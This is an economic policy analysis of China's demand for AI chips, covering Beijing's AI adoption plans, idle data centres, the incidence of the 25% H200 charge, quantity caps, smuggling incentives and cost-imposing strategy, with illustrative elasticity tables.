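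Recent policy puts more emphasis on using AI widely. In August 2025 China's cabinet published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services, health care and government. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy and society to have adopted AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan sets no target for overtaking the leading American models and does not mention artificial general intelligence.

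Xi said something similar in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In July he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was mainly complaining about duplication and waste, but a leader who thought compute would decide the country's future might be expected to welcome the provinces' enthusiasm.

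In its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, the Party called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies that includes integrated circuits and basic software. For AI, it called for seizing the commanding heights of industrial application. The most urgent language is about making chips at home, which fits the decision to leave foreign chips in storage.

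Using AI widely still takes a great deal of compute, because every query needs some. But a hospital or factory can often use a smaller model on an older chip, and can drop the least valuable uses when prices rise. Demand under a policy of wide use should therefore be more elastic than the demand of a state racing to train the best model.

There is also evidence that Beijing takes the race more seriously than its plans suggest. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI, using a Chinese term that can also mean "artificial general intelligence". The AI Plus plan calls for faster progress on very large computing clusters. China's military has expected for years that AI will transform warfare, and its plans for "intelligentised" war don't depend on how widely industry adopts AI.

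CSIS notes that in 2023 the Party created a commission on science and technology led by Ding Xuexiang, one of China's most senior leaders. Ding also controls the group that directs money to semiconductor "bottleneck technologies". This gives Beijing a way to concentrate resources quickly if it decides to.

CSIS also argues that a weaker rival has good reasons to hide its intentions. China could conceal a large cluster at an aluminium smelter, where its electricity use would not stand out. China's national computing network aimed for 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), about a thirtieth of what the leading American laboratories had at the end of 2024. CSIS thinks a published target like this may be a deliberate distraction, meant to look ambitious without provoking a strong American response.

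A crash programme could be secret, so its absence from public documents is only weak evidence that Beijing doesn't have one. But secrecy can't easily explain the H200 decisions. A government secretly racing to build a decisive system would still want the chips, and Beijing could have let Alibaba and Tencent import them openly with little suspicion, since Washington had already approved the sales. On balance, Beijing appears to regard AI as one of several strategic technologies, and domestic chipmaking as at least as urgent.

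### Idle state-backed data centres

China has also left many of its own AI chips idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. In July industry sources told Reuters that many data centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. Local governments had backed thousands of them, often in western provinces with cheap land and electricity.

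China could have been short of good computing capacity despite these figures. Many of the idle centres had weak or mismatched chips, poor software or operators with no experience of AI. Some were too far from big cities to answer users' queries quickly. A laboratory that needs 20,000 closely connected Nvidia chips can't replace them with 200 idle ones in each of a hundred towns.

The idle centres do more to undermine the idea that state spending on compute reflects urgent security needs. Local officials had other reasons to build, such as meeting growth targets, attracting investment and obtaining subsidies. Their spending is therefore a poor guide to what Beijing would pay for military or frontier AI.

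The state can also use idle capacity instead of buying more chips. Raising utilisation from 25% to 50% would double an existing data centre's output for the price of better software, networking and electricity. Beijing was planning to connect public computing centres by 2028 so that they could sell their surplus capacity. Demand for AI has grown enormously since these reports, and the shortages of 2026 have probably brought some of the idle chips into use, particularly the better ones.

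### Secure supply and the long run

Beijing's decisions make more sense if it is buying both compute and secure supply, meaning chips that a foreign government can't cut off. An H200 provides compute but not secure supply, whereas an Ascend provides less compute for the money but a more secure supply.

China pays heavily for security of supply. Beijing subsidises electricity for data centres that use domestic chips, and in 2024 it launched its third semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion. CSIS describes a Huawei programme to remove American components from its entire supply chain, including chip-design software. If any Chinese demand is close to inelastic, it is probably the demand for secure supply.

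Whether refusing imports is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the state looks. In an example with invented figures, China starts out producing chips that supply 20 units of compute a year and could import another 100. Domestic output grows 20% a year if China imports the chips, but 50% a year if it refuses them, helped by guaranteed customers.

| Year | New compute with imports | New compute without imports |
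|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 |
| 5 | 141 | 101 |
| 6 | 150 | 152 |
| 10 | 203 | 769 |

Refusing imports gives China more new compute per year from the sixth year. The advantage comes sooner if Washington stops the sales, because a China that had relied on imports would then have only 41 units of new compute in the fifth year instead of 101. But over the first five years combined, refusing imports leaves China with about 60% less new compute. A government would accept that only if it expected the contest to last much longer than five years, or the imports to stop.

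The example favors the policy by assuming that refusing imports greatly speeds up domestic growth. But Huawei is limited more by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory than by a lack of customers. If refusing imports raised domestic growth only from 20% to 25%, China would still add less compute in the tenth year than if it had imported (149 units against 203). Beijing could then defend the policy only as insurance against losing access to imports.

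Demand for Nvidia chips also becomes more elastic as Chinese companies rewrite their software and new chip factories open. If the elasticity is 0.2 over one year and 1.5 over ten, a permanent 25% price rise cuts purchases by about 4% at first and 28% after ten years. These elasticities are also illustrative, and nobody has measured a ten-year elasticity for AI chips.

Uncertainty about access can have the same effect with no change in price. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington halted sales of the H20, allowed them again, and then offered the H200. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington would eventually reverse itself again, and invest in domestic chips even while American ones were cheap.

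## What inelastic demand would mean for export controls

The United States can restrict China's access to chips by charging extra for them or by limiting how many it sells. Inelastic demand weakens a charge much more than a limit, because a charge's effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Under a limit of 100,000 chips, Chinese buyers who will pay more can bid up the price but still get only 100,000 chips.

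### How buyers and sellers share a charge

A charge opens a wedge between what the buyer pays and what the seller keeps. Let εd be the price elasticity of demand and εs the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in the quantity offered when sellers receive 1% more. Suppose a 1% wedge raises the buyer's price by b% and lowers the seller's by (1 − b)%. Buyers then want εd·b% fewer chips, and sellers offer εs·(1 − b)% fewer. The two reductions must match, so b = εs/(εd + εs), and:

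percentage fall in quantity = εdεs/(εd + εs) × percentage wedge

If sellers will supply any number of chips at the going price (εs is infinite), buyers pay the whole charge, and quantity falls by εd% for each 1% of wedge. If the number of chips is fixed (εs is zero), sellers pay the whole charge, and buyers get as many chips as before. Quantity also stays the same if εd is zero, but then buyers pay the charge.

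Nvidia's supply to China can be elastic even when its total output is fixed, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere. Suppose China buys 10% of the output, and the elasticity of demand elsewhere is 0.5. If Nvidia's price falls by 1%, other buyers take 0.5% more of their 90%, which leaves 4.5% fewer chips for China. The elasticity of supply to China is therefore 4.5. If εd is 0.55, Chinese buyers would pay about 89% of a small charge.

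The H200 may be an exception. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock in late 2025, but worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had dropped to 23,000 in the last quarter, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia had few other customers at that price, so to clear its stock it might have absorbed part of a charge. If εs were 0.5, a 25% charge would raise the Chinese price by only about 11% and cut purchases by about 6%.

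### The January 2026 terms for the H200

The 25% charge is legally an import duty on chips that arrive in the United States for testing, as Tang and Tran explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It also bars drawback, the refund importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

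A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets the quantity limits. An exporter must keep to the cap of half of American sales and certify that its exports will not delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American customers.

Suppose Chinese companies would buy one million H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. If they pay the whole 25% charge, the price rises to $33,750. With an elasticity of 0.55, Lichtenberg's estimate for American weapons, they buy about 12% fewer chips and spend about 11% more.

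| | No charge | 25% charge |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 1,000,000 | 885,000 |
| Chinese spending | $27.0 billion | $29.9 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue | $27.0 billion | $23.9 billion |
| US government's revenue | none | $6.0 billion |

The cap of about 850,000 chips is tighter than this. It would limit sales to that number with or without the charge, so the charge would only change how buyers, Nvidia and the US government divided the money. The charge would reduce sales further only if the elasticity were above about 0.73.

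Actual demand may have been much higher. According to IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Starting from two million, the charge alone would cut sales below 850,000 only if the elasticity were above 3.8. But those orders are weak evidence of what companies wanted, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they want.

Beijing's limits kept sales far below the American cap, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November, so the charge never got a fair test.

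When factories are full, fewer sales to China can also mean more chips for American buyers. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both chips use the same type of memory. The United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. In the example, the 115,000 H200s that China no longer bought would free enough memory for about 87,000 B200s. This doesn't apply to H200s already in Nvidia's warehouses.

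### What a fivefold price does to relative compute

The 25% charge is much smaller than the fivefold to sixfold markups that sellers quote for smuggled B300s. The table compares their effects on a state that would buy half as much compute as its rival at equal prices. Each row assumes that the state pays the full increase on all its chips and that its rival's purchases don't change.

| Price rise | Elasticity | Change in quantity | Spending (before = 1) | Rival's lead (before = 2.0) | Delay |
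|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | −4% | 1.20 | 2.1 | 10 days |
| 25% | 0.55 | −12% | 1.11 | 2.3 | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 1 | −20% | 1.00 | 2.5 | 7 weeks |
| Fivefold | 0.2 | −28% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2 months |
| Fivefold | 0.55 | −59% | 2.1 | 4.8 | 7 months |
| Fivefold | 1 | −80% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 12 months |

*The rival's lead is its compute purchases divided by the state's.*

The delay is the time the state needs to reach the compute it would otherwise have had. The calculation assumes that the state's compute grows fivefold a year, which is IFP's figure for the growth in compute used to train frontier models since 2020. A single country's chip purchases could easily grow more slowly, which would make the delays longer.

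Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) say in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that recent Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. If the price of compute rose fivefold and the elasticity were 0.55, the resulting seven-month delay would be large by comparison.

Domestic chips would reduce the effect of export controls. If the state gets 40% of its new compute from its own manufacturers at an unchanged price, quintupling the price of imports at an elasticity of 0.55 raises its rival's lead to 3.1 rather than 4.8.

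### Limits on quantity

If export controls halve the supply of chips, buyers end up with half as many however inelastic their demand is, but the price rises more when demand is less elastic. The price doubles at an elasticity of 1, rises to about 3.5 times its original level at 0.55, and rises to 32 times at 0.2. At 32 times the US price, a B300 server would cost almost $18 million, so buyers would probably reach their budget limits before the price rose that far.

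A limit can also lower prices elsewhere, because sellers look for other customers, as Asian data centres did after the November rule on remote access. American customers may therefore get some of the compute that Chinese companies lose.

The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could still reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress replied that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's total revenue. If she is right, other customers will buy the chips that Chinese companies would have rented.

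A limit works only if it covers every way of getting the compute. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and that some of this training may have happened in data centres abroad. Tang and Tran expected tighter rules on renting compute to push companies towards buying hardware, including smuggled hardware.

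### Profits from smuggling

Economists who study trade barriers have long pointed out that a larger price gap gives people more reason to get around the barrier. A smuggler who buys B300 servers for $550,000 each and sells them in China for $3 million each breaks even if the authorities seize 82% of shipments. In late 2025, when a server cost about $500,000 and sold in China for about $590,000, the break-even rate was only 15%. These figures leave out transport, bribes and the risk of prison, and several middlemen usually share the profit.

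Inelastic demand also makes it easier for smugglers to replace a route that the authorities close. The price jumps, and the remaining smugglers bring in more chips. The lasting reduction is:

percentage fall in quantity = share of supply removed × εd/(εd + εs)

Suppose the elasticity of supply from the remaining smugglers, εs, is 1 and the authorities close a route that carried 10% of the chips. Chinese purchases fall by 5% if the elasticity of demand is 1, by 3.5% if it is 0.55 and by 1.7% if it is 0.2. The effect of a limit that leaves other routes open therefore depends on the elasticity of demand.

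Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the lucrative trade in smuggled chips is growing faster than the government's ability to contain it. Some of the chips have reached state-linked networks. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes one case and includes Nvidia's response that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket".

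However, high profits don't prove that smuggling is growing. The markup on B300s rose while traders were reporting smaller supplies, as would happen if enforcement were working. Every smuggled B300 starts with a legitimate sale by Nvidia or a server manufacturer, so closer checks on those sales can keep εs low even when profits are very high. With an εs of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 0.55, closing the same route would cut purchases by 8.5%.

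The drop in sales of restricted chips after the H20's return in 2025 suggests that legal sales can take business from smugglers. But legal sales with a 25% charge undercut smugglers only on the chips covered, and only if buyers can get as many as they want. The H200 terms don't cover the B300, and their cap leaves some demand for smugglers to meet. Washington could in principle allow B300 sales with a 400% charge. That would keep the Chinese price at five times the American one and send the markup to the US government, but smugglers would still have a strong incentive to undercut that price.

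### Imposing costs on a rival

A higher price may be useful even if a rival buys almost as many chips, because it leaves the rival less money for other purposes. Defence planners call this a cost-imposing strategy. Andrew Marshall, who led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973, argued that the United States should compete in ways that made the Soviet Union spend heavily in response. The usual example is the strategic bomber. To defend its enormous borders against American bombers, the Soviet Union spent heavily on radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, which threatened the United States less than offensive weapons would have.

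This strategy works only if demand is inelastic. If Beijing plans to spend $10 billion on chips and the price rises fivefold, it will spend $36 billion at an elasticity of 0.2. The extra $26 billion equals more than 9% of its announced defence budget. At an elasticity of 0.55, the extra spending is about $11 billion, or 4% of that budget. At an elasticity of 1, Beijing still spends $10 billion but gets a fifth as many chips.

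The extra money also has to come from spending that matters to the United States. If Alibaba pays more for chips, its shareholders lose, but Chinese naval spending may not change. A ministry that pays more from a fixed budget may have to give up ships or missiles, which is closer to what Marshall had in mind.

China's loss from higher prices also depends on who receives the extra money. The US government collects the 25% charge. Much of the markup on a smuggled server goes to middlemen, and those in China may spend or invest it there. A military laboratory that pays $3 million has less money for other equipment, but China as a whole loses less than the full markup. An effective ban takes no money out of China directly, because buyers keep what they would have spent on American chips.

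A cost-imposing strategy can also hurt the country that uses it. Bloomfield and Gordon describe export controls as a tax on the American companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead. They cite Federal Reserve research that found chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. They argue that smaller markets lead companies to invest less in research, and propose tax credits to make up for the lost sales.

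One reply is that chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce, so Chinese demand raises prices without increasing output. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that this may be true in the short run, but think the size of the market still affects long-term investment. That seems right, although a charge should do much less damage than a ban. In the H200 example, the charge costs Nvidia about $3 billion in revenue, while a ban would cost it all $27 billion unless other customers bought the chips.

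### Investment in Chinese chips

High prices for American chips make Chinese ones more competitive. A Chinese chip that costs three times as much as Nvidia's per unit of performance is a poor choice at normal prices. If Nvidia's price rises fivefold, the Chinese chip is 40% cheaper than Nvidia's for the same performance. Its manufacturer can then charge more, use the profit to expand and show investors that customers are waiting. The Federal Reserve research cited by Bloomfield and Gordon found that Chinese companies turned to suppliers outside the United States, including domestic ones.

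As China's domestic supply grows, a high price for Nvidia's chips reduces purchases more. With the earlier illustrative elasticities of 0.2 at first and 1.5 in the long run, quintupling the price cuts purchases by 28% at first and eventually by 91%. China's loss of compute would be much smaller than 91%, because domestic chips would replace many of the missing ones. Over time, the same control would therefore reduce Nvidia's sales more while depriving China of less compute.

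But money alone can't remove the main obstacles to expanding Chinese chip production quickly, which are the controls on high-bandwidth memory and advanced production equipment. Much of the investment would probably happen anyway, since Beijing was subsidising its chip industry before the B300 markup appeared, and it turned away H200s at ordinary prices. Tang and Tran report that Beijing approved some imports only on the condition that buyers also bought domestic chips, and they doubt that the H200 sales were changing its push for self-reliance.

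Investors also have to consider how long the high prices will last. According to 方, President Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is available. A chip factory can take that long to build, so a markup that investors expect to disappear should attract less investment than a permanent one. A stable restriction may therefore do more to build up Chinese competitors than a temporary one with the same markup.

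Chatham House, like Kumar, expects more efficient algorithms to make up for some of the missing chips. If they do, a large fall in Chinese chip purchases would be a misleading measure of success.

### Which policies depend on the claim

| Policy and purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charging for legal sales to reduce China's compute | The claim is false |
| Selling chips that are costlier to use, such as the B30A, to slow China down | The claim is false |
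| Removing the 25% charge to win more Chinese customers | The claim is false |
| Charging for legal sales to drain China's budget | The claim is true |
| Ending controls because China will pay whatever it takes | The claim is true, and controls mainly raise prices |
| Closing one smuggling route among many | Works better if the claim is false |
| Banning or capping sales when buyers have no other source | Does not depend on the claim |
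| Giving tax credits to American chipmakers for lost sales | Does not depend on the claim |

Kumar's case for ending chip controls requires both that demand is inelastic and that China can get the chips, or good enough replacements, by paying more. If a limit leaves too few chips to buy, being willing to pay more doesn't help Beijing.

IFP's case against selling the B30A requires only that demand be inelastic over a small price range. If Beijing would easily cover the 20% cost penalty of using the weaker chip, selling that chip in place of a better one would do little to slow China down, and Washington would have to limit the number sold.

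The 25% charge on the H200 is harder to justify as a security measure. If demand is inelastic, the charge brings in money but barely reduces Chinese compute. With an elasticity of 2, it would cut purchases by 36%, but that would also undermine the commercial reason for allowing the sales. The cap can restrict China's compute in either case, if officials enforce it and buyers can't make up the difference by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.
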